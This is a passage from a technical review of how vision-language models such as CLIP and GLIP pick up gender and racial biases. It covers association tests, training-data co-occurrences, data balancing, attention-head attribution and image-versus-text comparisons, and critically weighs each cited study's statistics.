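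The researchers also computed each correlation within a single group. A high ρ for Black women means that, among Black women's faces, those with the lowest scores retrieved the most negative words. It doesn't show that Black women's faces retrieved more negative words than White men's, and a model that treated all six groups alike could still have a ρ of 0.9 for each. Differences within a group might come from anything that makes one face look more cheerful than another. The 1,000 faces are also not independent, because they were made by blending roughly 100 photographs per group.

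The association scores are evidence of bias between groups. Black women had the most negative average (−1.43), followed by Black men (−1.31). White men and women scored 0.44 and 0.45, and Asian women 1.21. These are z-scores, so they measure how the groups compare with one another, not how large the bias is. They also combine faces with written labels, so they don't isolate the image encoder.

Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not fully establish causation and that finding the origin of the biases is a separate question. Their results support the narrower conclusion that when someone uses a dual encoder for search without further training, its association scores are a good guide to the tone of what it retrieves.

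Building an LMM involves further training, so this conclusion may not carry over. *From Global to Local* (2025), which examines bias transfer in CLIP, cites earlier work in which bias from pretraining had little effect on a model's behaviour after fine-tuning. It also cites a study of vision models in which pretraining bias affected the fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning data was scarce or itself biased.

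### Associations without text

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) isolated the image encoders of 131 CLIP models by using pictures to represent both the groups of people and pleasantness. On average, pictures of women were closer to pleasant pictures than pictures of men were, and pictures of White people were closer than pictures of Black people. Pictures of older people were also closer than pictures of younger people, the opposite of what tests on people usually find.

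When words replaced the pleasant and unpleasant pictures, the average result for race reversed, with pictures of Black people closer to the pleasant words. A test that includes the text encoder can therefore give the wrong impression of the image encoder. The reversed result also conflicts with the z-scores from the Chicago faces, perhaps because the race test has only six pictures per group, which is too few to settle the question.

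An image model can learn such associations without captions. Steed and Caliskan tested two models trained without labels or captions on the 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard research collection. iGPT learned to predict the next pixel of a picture, and SimCLRv2 learned to match two distorted versions of the same picture.

iGPT and SimCLRv2 both associated men with careers and women with family, with effect sizes of 0.62 and 0.74 respectively. They also associated White people with tools and Black people with weapons. At least one of the two models reproduced the human association in eight of 15 tests.

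The two models disagreed on several of the other tests. iGPT associated men with science (*d* = 0.44), while SimCLRv2 did not (−0.10). The association between thin people and pleasantness was 1.67 in iGPT and −0.30 in SimCLRv2. Steed and Caliskan counted any result with *p* below 0.1 as significant. Of the 30 results, 13 were significant, while about three would be expected by chance. The career result is among the more convincing, because the test used 40 pictures of each gender and the *p*-value was well below 0.1 in both models. The test of race and pleasantness found nothing significant, but it used only six pictures per group.

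Steed and Caliskan suggest that the models learned the associations from the settings in which people appear. In OpenImages, a similar collection of web pictures, women appear more often than men in homes and hotels, and men more often in industrial and construction scenes. A model that learns to recognize settings could pick up this pattern without any text. They did not test this explanation by changing the training pictures.

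They also gave iGPT ten artificial faces, cropped below the neck, and let it complete each picture eight times. A bikini or low-cut top appeared in 52.5% of the completions for women, and a suit or other career clothing appeared in 42.5% of those for men. Yet the association tests had found very little significant bias in the features that iGPT uses to predict pixels, so a model can evidently produce stereotyped pictures even when these tests find little bias in its features.

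Other results may overstate social bias. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) found associations in early layers, before concepts such as "person" form. Many of the associations involving skin tone and weight were connected to simple features such as pixel brightness. If a test's pleasant pictures are brighter, a model may represent lighter faces as more similar to them only because of brightness.

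Models trained without captions show that pictures can be a source of bias, but not how much of CLIP's bias comes from them. A direct test would be to train two encoders on the same pictures, only one with captions, and compare their associations. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained such a pair, CLIP and DINO, which uses images alone, with the same data, architecture and training configuration. The two reached similar accuracy on ImageNet, but CLIP's vectors captured more about object categories and text in the picture, while DINO's responded more to colours and styles. This suggests that captions direct an encoder towards the kind of concepts that occupational stereotypes involve, but the study did not measure social bias.

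### Co-occurrences in CLIP's training data

If most pictures captioned "nurse" show women, contrastive training can bring the vectors for images of women closer to the vector for "nurse". Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tested how well such co-occurrences predict a model's associations in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs that developers have used to train open versions of CLIP.

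The researchers used automatic detectors and classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of almost 200 million people in the collection. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they found the pictures whose captions contained the word, kept those that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women. They then measured how much closer CLIP places the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men.

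The share of women in the data predicted CLIP's associations well. The correlation was 0.84 when the test pictures came from LAION-400M, and 0.75 and 0.80 with pictures from two other sources. A straight line explained 71%, 57% and 64% of the variation, respectively (R²). The pattern held across 12 CLIP models.

Girrbach and colleagues say that co-occurrences linearly predict 60–70% of the gender bias in the models. This figure is an R², which measures how well the data predicts which words lean towards women or men relative to other words. It would stay the same if CLIP also moved every occupation towards men by the same amount, so it doesn't show that balancing the data would remove 60–70% of the bias. The measure of CLIP's bias also uses word vectors, so the result applies to the image and text encoders together.

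The co-occurrences can have different causes. Pictures captioned "nurse" may mostly show women because most nurses are women, because photographers choose female nurses, or because people call female doctors nurses. The counts don't distinguish between these causes.

The collection contains racial associations too. Among pictures whose captions include one of 63 crime-related words, the share showing people perceived as Middle Eastern is 206% higher than in the collection as a whole. The share is 51% higher for people perceived as Black and 22% lower for people perceived as White. Girrbach and colleagues could not determine whether the models inherit such patterns, because too few of the social categories appeared with people who were not White.

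### Changing the data

Retraining a model on altered data can show that the data caused its bias, which a correlation between bias in the data and bias in the model cannot. For *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs. They trained some on the original data and others on a version in which men and women were equally common and gender did not correlate with occupation. A third version also removed correlations between gender and related objects, such as computers and briefcases.

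The measure of association was the average difference between the probabilities that a model assigned to occupations for pictures of men and for pictures of women. Longer training on the original data increased the association, and training on balanced data reduced it. The reduction depended on how long the model trained on balanced data, regardless of whether that data came first or last. These results support the claim that the training pairs produce part of the association much more strongly than a correlation would.

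The researchers identified gender and occupation in both captions and pictures and balanced them together, so the result is not evidence that captions rather than pictures are responsible. A short final stage of training on balanced data reduced a model's general tendency to prefer "man" to "woman" for unrelated pictures, but had less effect on the link between gender and occupation. Removing correlations with related objects made that link harder to reduce, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy all the constraints at once. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing data helps but is not enough to make a model behave fairly.

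Comparisons of existing models also point to the training data. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues studied 131 models and fitted a regression to 3,406 effect sizes, with the training dataset, its size, the architecture and the number of parameters as predictors. Only the choice of dataset had a significant effect. Models trained on DFN, which a neural network filtered for quality, had effect sizes 0.608 higher on average than models trained on CC12M, whose makers replaced people's names with a generic word. Models trained on LAION had effect sizes 0.333 higher than those trained on CC12M.

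The regression does not show that DFN increases social bias by that amount, because the 26 tests include associations between flowers and pleasantness, or weapons and unpleasantness. These associations tend to be stronger in more capable models, so a dataset that improves a model's knowledge of flowers also raises the average. The tests also cover only pleasantness, and gender bias may be strongest elsewhere. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024), an audit of four CLIP models, found by far the most gender bias in occupations.

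Studies disagree about how dataset size affects bias. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues found no effect, and note that this contradicts an earlier comparison of nine CLIP models, in which larger datasets were associated with less bias. Girrbach and colleagues cite two audits that found more bias in models trained on two billion LAION image-text pairs than in those trained on 400 million.

### Does scale help?

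In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) compared 194 public dual encoders, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, to test whether larger models rely less on spurious cues. These are features that often accompany the right answer but don't determine it.

In one of their tests, CelebA, the model must tell whether a celebrity in a photograph has blonde hair. Gender is the spurious cue, because few of the blonde celebrities are men. In the other, UrbanCars, the model must tell whether a car is an urban or a country type, while the background and a nearby object can both suggest the wrong answer. For each test, the researchers divided the pictures into groups, such as blonde men, and recorded the model's accuracy on its worst group. They compared this with ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

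| | ImageNet, overall | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Mean change with a larger model, all else equal | +2.63 points | −0.56 points | −4.22 points |

The last row is the most informative because it covers 26 comparisons of models with the same family, training data, resolution and patch size. On CelebA, the larger model did worse in 16 of them. The positive correlation of 0.48 across all models therefore probably reflects other advantages large models tend to have, such as better data.

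Only CelebA involves a demographic group, and its association between gender and hair colour is not a stereotype like the one linking women with nursing. The study shows that scale does not reliably stop a model from using gender as a shortcut, but it does not measure occupational associations.

Sarridis and colleagues instead recommend selecting training data carefully, and report that this improves worst-group accuracy by up to 25 points. That figure comes from UrbanCars, where models trained on the filtered collection DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% and those trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1%. On CelebA, where the spurious cue is gender, the same two groups of models scored 78.0% and 77.7%, so the advantage almost disappears.

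Models trained on DFN-5B, the largest version of DFN, had the best average on CelebA, at 86.2%, even though DFN had the highest bias in the regression by Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues. The two results are compatible because a model can recognize a blonde man's hair correctly and still place men and women at different distances from pleasant words. A developer who chose an encoder for its CelebA score would not know which associations it had learned.

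## Which parts of CLIP's image encoder carry the associations?

Researchers can measure what each of the 384 attention heads in CLIP's ViT-L/14 adds to the final image vector, describe many of them in words, and remove a head to see whether the gap between men and women narrows. Two studies using different pictures and methods found that the same head in the last layer carries gender information that affects occupation labels. Removing it greatly reduces some stereotyped errors but leaves most of the measured bias in place.

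### The image vector as a sum

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) introduced the decomposition behind this work in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. Once all the heads and feed-forward blocks have added their outputs to the residual stream, CLIP multiplies the class token by a matrix *P* to get the image vector *v*. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and then adding the results, so:

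$$v = P z_0+\sum_{l}\sum_{h} c_{l,h}+\sum_{l} P m_l$$

Here *z*₀ is the starting value of the class token, *m*ₗ is what the feed-forward block in layer *l* adds to it, and *c*ₗ,ₕ is the contribution of head *h* in layer *l*. Each head's contribution is a weighted sum over the positions *i* in the picture:

$$c_{l,h}=\sum_{i} P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W^{l,h}\,z_i^{l}$$

The vector $z_i^{l}$ is the layer's input at position *i*, α is the head's attention weight for that position, and *W* is the head's learned matrix. CLIP also rescales the class token before the last step, and Gandelsman and colleagues include this rescaling in *P*.

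These contributions lie in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so the dot product of a head's contribution with the text vector for "nurse" measures how much that head raises or lowers the image's similarity to "nurse". If a head adds 0.03 to a photograph's similarity to "nurse" and 0.01 to its similarity to "doctor", it shifts the result 0.02 towards "nurse", which is enough to decide a close case.

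The feed-forward blocks add little directly to the encoder's output. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced all of these blocks' direct contributions with averages over many photographs, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to the attention layers, starting with the earliest, also made little difference until the last four layers, which contain 64 of the 384 attention heads.

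However, the sum shows only direct contributions, not what one head passes on to another.

### How TextSpan labels a head

To describe the heads in words, Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm called TextSpan. It chooses from 3,498 short descriptions generated by ChatGPT, such as "A photo of a woman" and "Image with a red color". For each head, it works as follows:

1. Collect the head's contributions for many photographs.
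2. Compute the dot product of every description's text vector with every contribution, and find the description whose values vary most between photographs.
3. Record that description, then remove its direction from the contributions and from the remaining descriptions.
4. Repeat, so that each new description accounts for variation that the earlier ones missed.

The labels therefore describe what makes a head's output vary between photographs. Some heads clearly specialise, for example in shapes, colours or the number of objects. Others are harder to categorise. One head's first two labels are "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man", but its next two are "Energetic children" and "An image with dogs". Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that many heads have no single clear role.

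They tested the labels on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. CLIP must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background can mislead it. In ViT-L/14, replacing the outputs of the heads labelled with locations with their averages raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so an improvement alone does not show that the right heads were removed.

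### Searching for gender heads

Yasser and colleagues applied the decomposition to gender and age. They used a ViT-L/14 trained on the public LAION-2B dataset, not OpenAI's original model. They used 25,416 FACET photographs of people in 42 occupations, after excluding ten classes, such as "student", that the model tended to choose when it was wrong.

First, they defined a direction for each concept by averaging the text vectors of five phrases, such as "Woman", "Feminine face" and "She" for "female". Then they averaged each head's contributions over all photographs of an occupation and compared the result with the directions for that occupation and for each gender. A head became a candidate if, for at least one occupation, it responded more strongly to one gender direction than to the others and was also somewhat related to the occupation.

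This ranking doesn't compare men and women in the same job. If most nurses in the photographs are women, a head that simply recognizes women will produce an average for nurses close to "female". That head could become a candidate even if it had no effect on occupation labels.

The number of candidate heads depended on two thresholds. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of threshold values. For each one, they replaced the contributions of the selected heads with their averages, and they kept the combination that reduced gender bias most without lowering accuracy. It selected four heads: L21H2, L21H10, L22H14 and L23H4. The names give the layer and the head, both counted from zero, so L23H4 is in the last of the 24 layers.

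As a further check, they added descriptions of the 42 occupations and six demographic groups to TextSpan's list. The labels for L23H4 then included "A photo of a woman" and the new description of men.

### Measuring the gap with Cramér's V

Yasser and colleagues measured bias with Cramér's V, which shows how strongly the model's labels depend on gender. For one occupation, let *O* be the number of people in group *g* who receive label *k*, and *E* the number expected if the labels did not depend on the group:

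$$\chi^2=\sum_{g}\sum_{k}\frac{(O_{gk}-E_{gk})^2}{E_{gk}}$$

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,(\min(G,K)-1)}}$$

*N* is the number of people, *G* the number of groups and *K* the number of labels. With two groups, *V* is the square root of χ²/*N*. It is 0 if men and women receive every label equally often, and 1 if they never receive the same label.

For example, the model labelled about 71 of 180 male doctors and 140 of 179 female doctors as nurses. If gender made no difference, the numbers would be about 106 and 105. If the labels are grouped into "nurse" and "any other label", χ² is about 55.7, so *V* is √(55.7/359), or 0.39. With all 42 labels, *V* is 0.399, so confusion with nurses accounts for nearly all of the difference in how the model labelled male and female doctors.

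A high *V* doesn't prove that the model is using gender. The model recognized 82.4% of male ball players but 33.3% of female ones, and misclassified 30% of the women as tennis players. Some of this difference may come from the sports, clothing or equipment in the photographs.

### What happened when they removed the heads

The effect on doctors was large and came mostly from L23H4:

| Heads averaged | *V* for doctors | Women labelled "nurse" | Women labelled "doctor" | Men labelled "nurse" | Men labelled "doctor" |
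|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 78.2% | 13.4% | 39.4% | 37.2% |
| L23H4 | 0.237 | 60.9% | 26.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |
| L21H2 | 0.355 | 74.3% | 14.0% | 39.4% | 36.7% |
| L21H10 | 0.356 | 73.7% | 16.2% | 38.9% | 37.8% |
| L22H14 | 0.402 | 78.8% | 13.4% | 39.4% | 36.7% |
| All four | 0.212 | 55.3% | 29.6% | 36.7% | 38.3% |

The labels for men hardly changed, while many female doctors previously labelled "nurse" were now labelled correctly. This would be expected if the heads had been adding gender information that counted against "doctor". Yasser and colleagues attribute 87% of the reduction to L23H4, because changing it alone lowers *V* by 0.162 and changing all four heads together lowers it by 0.187. But this is not a true share, because the effects overlap. The reductions from changing each head separately add up to 0.246.

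Head L22H14 had almost no effect on the results for doctors. Gandelsman and colleagues' labels for that head begin with "A silver color", so it may not be a gender head.

L23H4 also had the largest effect on craftspeople. Averaging all four heads raised the share of female craftspeople the model recognized from 31.6% to 41.1% but lowered the share for men from 41.5% to 38.6%, so the model went from recognizing men more often to recognizing women more often.

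Across all occupations, averaging the four heads reduced *V* for gender from 0.381 to 0.362, while overall accuracy rose from 64.30% to 64.72%. As a control, Yasser and colleagues drew ten random sets of four heads from the same layers. For these sets, *V* stayed at 0.381 on average (standard deviation 0.002). The effect is therefore specific to the chosen heads, not a general result of removing heads from late layers.

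The size of the effect is less certain, because the same photographs and measure were used both to choose the thresholds and to report the result. The random sets were not selected in a similar way. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the difference is so large, but a test on new photographs would give a better estimate.

### Most of the bias remains

A fall from 0.381 to 0.362 is only about 5%. The large improvement for doctors is not typical, and most of the measured gender bias has not been traced to specific parts of the encoder.

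Even the 5% is hard to interpret, because Yasser and colleagues do not explain how they combined the occupations into one figure. The 0.381 can't be the average over the 19 occupations with significant gender differences, since the values they report for the five most biased occupations imply an average below 0.28. If they put all the photographs into one table, part of the 0.381 would reflect correct classifications, because even a perfect classifier would label more women than men as nurses if more of the nurses in the photographs were women.

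Removing the heads improved results for 11 of the 19 occupations, but worsened them for seven and left one unchanged. Accuracy rose by 7.6 percentage points for doctors but fell by 5.4 for nurses, probably because being a woman had counted as evidence for the label "nurse". Yasser and colleagues therefore recommend the procedure for diagnosis rather than repair.

The search failed for age. Averaging the three candidate heads, one of which was again L23H4, lowered *V* only from 0.224 to 0.222. Among guards, the occupation with the largest age gap, *V* rose slightly, and the model still recognized only 44.8% of the older guards. Information about age may be spread over many heads, or the text-based ranking may have chosen the wrong ones. The test on guards was weak because it included only 29 older people.

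Some of the missing gender bias may come from earlier layers. Yasser and colleagues concentrated on the last four, where averaging a head's output has a measurable effect. They also changed only the head's term in the final sum, so later layers still received its original output. Their method therefore can't detect, for example, a head in layer 10 that affects the label only through L23H4.

Removing more of the late heads doesn't solve the problem either. In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) used ChatGPT to summarize each head's five TextSpan labels as one concept, then disabled every head whose labels all fitted its concept. In the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, they disabled 21 of the last 64 heads, including L23H4, whose concept was "People".

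Madasu and colleagues measured bias by searching a collection of faces for 104 occupations and calculating how far the results overrepresented one group. Disabling these heads in this model lowered the gender score from 43.02 to 39.17 (9%), but it also lowered accuracy on Food-101, a test of recognizing dishes, from 91.02% to 86.45%. In OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the race score rose slightly. Madasu and colleagues call these heads the primary contributors to social bias, but they report no bias scores after disabling other heads, so their results can't show that these heads contribute more than others.

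### Separating misleading heads from useful ones

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) had already found L23H4 with a different method, Locate-Then-Correct. It separates heads that carry a misleading attribute, such as gender, from heads that carry features of the correct class, such as a stethoscope. They describe the method in *Debiasing CLIP*, which the machine-learning conference ICML lists for 2026 as *Locate then Correct*.

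The method uses pictures in which the attribute suggests the wrong class, such as a waterbird on land. It records which head contributes most to the choice between the two classes in each picture, then compares the pictures that CLIP gets wrong with those it gets right. It classifies heads that matter more in the wrong answers as misleading and those that matter more in the right answers as class heads.

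Yeo and colleagues replace the contributions of misleading heads with their averages. For class heads, they ask the language model GPT-4o to list visual differences between the two classes. The difference between the text vectors of two contrasting features gives a direction *u*, which they scale to length 1. They then project the head's contribution *z* onto *u* and add the result to *z*:

$$z \leftarrow z+\langle z,u\rangle\,u$$

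If *z* had a component of 0.3 along *u*, that component is now 0.6, and everything at right angles to *u* stays the same. The orthogonal projection therefore strengthens evidence about the class but doesn't remove gender.

They tested the method on background bias with Waterbirds and CounterAnimal, which contains animals in usual and unusual settings. For gender bias, they used GenderBias-VL, which contains generated pictures of workers of both genders in 177 occupations. They chose the heads using 25 of the occupations and tested them on the other 152, which avoids the circularity in Yasser and colleagues' selection. Their bias score is the average difference in accuracy between pictures of men and pictures of women.

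The results for ViT-L/14 show how much each edit contributes:

| Edit | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | Gender gap, ten worst occupations | Gender gap, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 54.7 | 12.9 |
| Average the misleading heads | 51.8 | 43.7 | 10.7 |
| Strengthen the class heads | 72.9 | 24.8 | 10.3 |
| Both | 74.6 | 18.0 | 9.8 |
| Both, on random heads | 15.2 | 35.3 | 14.6 |

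With both edits, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds also rose from 49.7% to 73.3% in ViT-B/16 and from 50.3% to 71.3% in the larger ViT-H/14. The abstract gives a gain of over 50% compared with other methods that need no training, but the lead over the best of these on Waterbirds was only 1.3 to 10.6 percentage points. On the unusual settings in CounterAnimal, ViT-L/14 barely improved, from 66.1% to 66.3%.

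The full method greatly reduced the gender gap for the ten worst occupations, but editing random heads also reduced it, from 54.7 to 35.3 points. Yeo and colleagues chose these occupations because the unedited model had the largest gaps there, so almost any change to the model is likely to shrink them. The results across all occupations are better evidence that the method found relevant heads, because it reduced the gap by about a quarter, from 12.9 to 9.8 points, while random edits increased it to 14.6.

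The table also shows that changing the heads that carry the misleading attribute is not always the best repair. Strengthening the class heads worked at least as well as averaging the gender heads, and much better for the ten worst occupations. A model that responds more strongly to a worker's tools and surroundings may rely less on gender even if its gender heads are unchanged.

### How far the result for L23H4 extends

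Yeo and colleagues used generated pictures and a different selection method and identified L23H4 as the main gender head in ViT-L/14, which makes Yasser and colleagues' finding more credible. In the other two sizes of CLIP, the main gender head was also in the last layer, and TextSpan again labeled it "A photo of a woman".

The two studies probably examined the same trained network, though. Yeo and colleagues' TextSpan labels for ViT-L/14 match those that Gandelsman and colleagues published for the version trained on LAION-2B. Madasu and colleagues found that the head in the same position in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had the concept "Objects", not "People". A developer repairing that model would have to do a new search for its gender heads.

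The two studies also don't show which heads supply gender information to LLaVA's language model. That model receives patch vectors from OpenAI's version of CLIP, not the class token.

They also don't show that L23H4 itself links women with nursing. The head may add something close to "nurse" when the picture shows a woman in scrubs, or it may add only "woman", while the text encoder places "nurse" close to "woman". In both cases, the image of a female doctor has a higher dot product with the text vector for "nurse" than the image of a male doctor does, and removing the head narrows the gap.

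Yeo and colleagues similarly found that, for birds, some heads carried the background itself and others carried its link with the type of bird. Averaging the outputs of the first kind made CLIP much worse at naming the background than averaging those of the second. For gender, the researchers could not separate recognizing a person's gender from linking it with an occupation, because the same heads did both.

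One way to test this is to remove the gender direction from the text vector for "nurse" and leave L23H4 unchanged. If the gap between male and female doctors then disappears, the head probably supplies only the person's gender, and the text encoder supplies the link with nursing.

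## Does more of the bias come from the image side or the text side?

Researchers have compared the image and text sides of models by removing gender from the picture or from the text, and by retraining one side at a time. Early studies of joint models suggested that bias came mainly from the text, while a study of an object detector suggested that it came from the image. A later study found that the image side contributed more to bias in CLIP and the language side contributed more in PaliGemma2. Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences between the models, but the experiments also changed the two sides by very unequal amounts.

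### Pictures that contradict a stereotype

Before LMMs, many multimodal models extended the language model BERT to process words together with regions of a picture. Ross, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*, adapted the embedding association test to two such models, VisualBERT and ViLBERT. In these models, a word's vector depends on the accompanying picture, so "lawyer" has a different vector when paired with a photograph of a male lawyer than with one of a female lawyer.

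The researchers collected 10,228 pictures from Google Images and two sets of captioned photographs, COCO and Conceptual Captions. They made three comparisons:

1. With pictures of both genders, is "man" closer to "lawyer" than to "teacher", compared with "woman"?
2. Does this difference disappear if the pictures for "woman" show only female lawyers and teachers, and those for "man" only male ones?
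3. Does the association of "man" or "woman" change when the lawyers and teachers in the pictures change gender?

The third comparison is the one that separates the two sides. Let *x* stand for words for men and *y* for words for women. *A*ₓ is "lawyer" with pictures of men and *A*ᵧ is "lawyer" with pictures of women, while *B*ₓ and *B*ᵧ are the same for "teacher". With *s* as the difference in mean cosine similarity, the measure is:

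$$\frac12\left(\left|\sum_x s(x,A_x,B_x)-\sum_x s(x,A_y,B_y)\right|+\left|\sum_y s(y,A_y,B_y)-\sum_y s(y,A_x,B_x)\right|\right)$$

It is zero if the gender of the people in the pictures makes no difference to the association.

In the first comparison, both models had biased associations. In the second, pictures that contradicted the stereotype weakened those associations only slightly. Most of the differences in the third were not significant, so Ross and colleagues concluded that the biases came largely from language.

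The evidence for this was mixed, and the answer depended on where the pictures came from. For gender and occupation in ViLBERT, the third comparison gave effect sizes between −0.25 and 0.40 with pictures from Google, but between 1.80 and 1.94, close to the maximum of 2, with pictures from Conceptual Captions. The vectors also came from the models' language output, which may favour the text in any comparison of the two sides.

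The version that Ross and colleagues published in 2021 reached the more moderate conclusion that both sides contribute, in proportions that vary between models, and that language dominates in VL-BERT. It covered four models and added a test in which the researchers hid either the relevant words or every image region that contained a person. In ViLBERT, the association of men with careers and women with family had an effect size of 1.00 with the words hidden and 0.87 with the people hidden, so either the text or the image was enough to sustain it.

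Even the result for VL-BERT is ambiguous. Hiding the words reduced its association between race and pleasantness to −0.01, while hiding the people left it at 0.95. But in four other tests, hiding the words produced an effect size of −1.99. Because effect sizes are relative, a value this extreme could come from tiny differences between nearly identical vectors.

Srinivasan and Bisk (2021), in *Worst of Both Worlds*, examined VL-BERT through its predictions instead. They hid a word in a caption, such as "purse" in "The woman is carrying a purse", and measured the probability that the model would restore it. To test the text side, they changed "woman" to "man" in the caption. To test the image side, they wrote "person" in the caption and compared photographs of women with photographs of men. The bias score for an object *E* is the logarithm of a ratio:

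$$B(E)=\ln\frac{P(E\mid\text{female})}{P(E\mid\text{male})}$$

For example, if the probability of "purse" were 0.4 with a woman and 0.1 with a man, the score would be ln 4, or about 1.39. A negative score would mean the model associates the object with men.

The researchers used six objects, each with six photographs of women and six of men. The gender in the text and in the picture both affected predictions for purses, aprons, briefcases and beer, but neither had much effect for suits and wine. Sometimes the predictions followed the stereotype rather than the object visible in the picture.

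They also compared VL-BERT, given no picture, with the original BERT, using 40 objects that people consider masculine or feminine. Training on captioned pictures had shifted the model's associations for most of the objects towards men. An association that appears when a model receives only text can therefore come from multimodal training, which makes it harder to separate the text side from the image side.

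Srinivasan and Bisk measured the effects of text and pictures separately, despite the words "Biases Compound" in their paper's title. To test whether the effects compound, they would have had to compare all four combinations of a male or female word with a male or female picture.

### False detections in GLIP

Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, reached the opposite conclusion from the first version of Ross and colleagues' paper. They studied GLIP, a model that takes a picture and a list of object names and marks the objects it finds. GLIP has an image encoder, a text encoder and a deep fusion encoder, in which image and text features influence each other.

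Their bias score uses false-positive rates (FPR). For each object, this is how often GLIP reports the object in photographs that don't contain it. The score adds up the differences between photographs of men and photographs of women:

$$\mathrm{Bias}=\sum_{\text{objects}}\left|\mathrm{FPR}(\text{object, men})-\mathrm{FPR}(\text{object, women})\right|$$

If GLIP wrongly reports a handbag in 5% of the women's photographs and 2% of the men's, handbags add 0.03 to the score. On COCO, with 66 objects, the score was 1.434, an average of about 2.2 percentage points per object. On PASCAL-Sentence, a collection with 20 object categories, it was 0.763. GLIP tended to wrongly report pets and indoor objects in photographs of women, and vehicles and other outdoor objects in photographs of men.

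Because the score uses absolute values, chance differences add up instead of cancelling. To estimate this noise, Weng and colleagues compared random halves of the photographs of each gender. On COCO, the scores were 0.278 for men and 0.359 for women, far below the 1.434 for the real comparison. On PASCAL-Sentence, they were 0.341 and 0.381, about half the score for the real comparison. Random halves exaggerate the noise somewhat because they contain fewer photographs than the full groups, but the COCO results are still clearly more reliable than the PASCAL-Sentence results.

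The researchers then removed gender from the images by masking the pixels that showed the person, and from the text by replacing "man" or "woman" with "person". They also tested a milder fix for each side.

| Change | COCO score | Reduction | PASCAL-Sentence score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.434 | – | 0.763 | – |
| Mask the person in the picture | 0.967 | 32.6% | 0.664 | 13.0% |
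| Make the gender words neutral | 1.212 | 15.5% | 0.720 | 5.6% |
| Repair on the image side | 1.118 | 22.0% | 0.694 | 9.0% |
| Repair on the text side | 1.322 | 7.8% | 0.754 | 1.2% |

In every row, the reduction is larger on the image side. Weng and colleagues describe the reductions as the share of the bias that image or text features account for. That claim is too strong, because the effects of the two changes overlap.

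One study used causal mediation analysis to trace bias through GLIP. While the model processed the original picture, the attention heads in the first layers of its image encoder were given the values they would have had with the person masked. Including more layers increased the indirect effect, and the heads together reproduced about 53% of the effect of masking the picture itself. In the text encoder, the largest change came at the sixth layer.

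In the fusion encoder, using the values from the masked picture lowered the COCO score by up to 0.260, or 18.1%. Using the values from the neutral text lowered it by up to 0.189, or 13.2%. On PASCAL-Sentence, the reductions were 10.8% with the masked picture and 0.5% with the neutral text.

Weng and colleagues' COCO figures don't support their conclusion that the image encoder contributes substantially more than the fusion encoder. Masking the person lowered the score by 0.467. The image encoder's attention heads carry 53% of that, or about 0.25, which is slightly less than the 0.260 for the fusion encoder. The 53% is not the whole image encoder's share of the effect, since everything from the pixels passes through that encoder.

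Changing both sides at once reduced the bias more than changing either alone, but by less than the sum of the separate reductions. Weng and colleagues infer that the associations on the two sides point in the same direction. That is plausible, because removing one of two opposing associations would tend to raise the bias score. However, the combined reduction may be smaller than the sum partly because of how the score works. Chance differences keep the score from reaching zero, so the first change leaves less for the second to remove.

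### How much gender did each change remove?

Masking a person removes not only gender but also clothing, posture and anything else the mask covers, such as part of a bag or a tennis racket. GLIP might report a laptop that isn't there because someone is sitting with bent arms. If the women in COCO sit indoors more often than the men, these errors will differ between the groups even if the model makes no use of gender, and masking would remove that difference too.

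The text, by contrast, had little gender to remove. GLIP's prompt is a list of categories, and the example Weng and colleagues give contains only objects, such as "teddy bear", "handbag" and "fork". They acknowledge that this simple format probably contributed to the text's small effect. A gender word could matter much more in a question such as "Is she the nurse?" The experiment compares deleting a person with changing a word or two, so the image's larger effect is hardly surprising.

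Comparing the repairs is fairer because both blur gender and leave most of the input unchanged. On the text side, the researchers swap the gender words, for example "man" for "woman", and average the text features of the original and swapped versions. On the image side, a face detector finds the faces, a classifier guesses each person's gender, and the researchers paste in a prepared face of the other gender. They then average the image features of the two versions.

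Pasting in a face leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, so the 22.0% reduction on COCO is better evidence than the masking result that visible gender itself affects GLIP's errors. Average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, fell only slightly on COCO, from 46.6 to 46.2. But pasting in any face could disturb the features, and Weng and colleagues report no control using a face of the same gender.

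The results show that most of the gender information GLIP uses in this task comes from the picture, as expected when the text is a list of objects. They don't show whether the image encoder or the fusion encoder links women with handbags, because hiding the woman's face would reduce the errors either way.

### VisoGender and the gender gap

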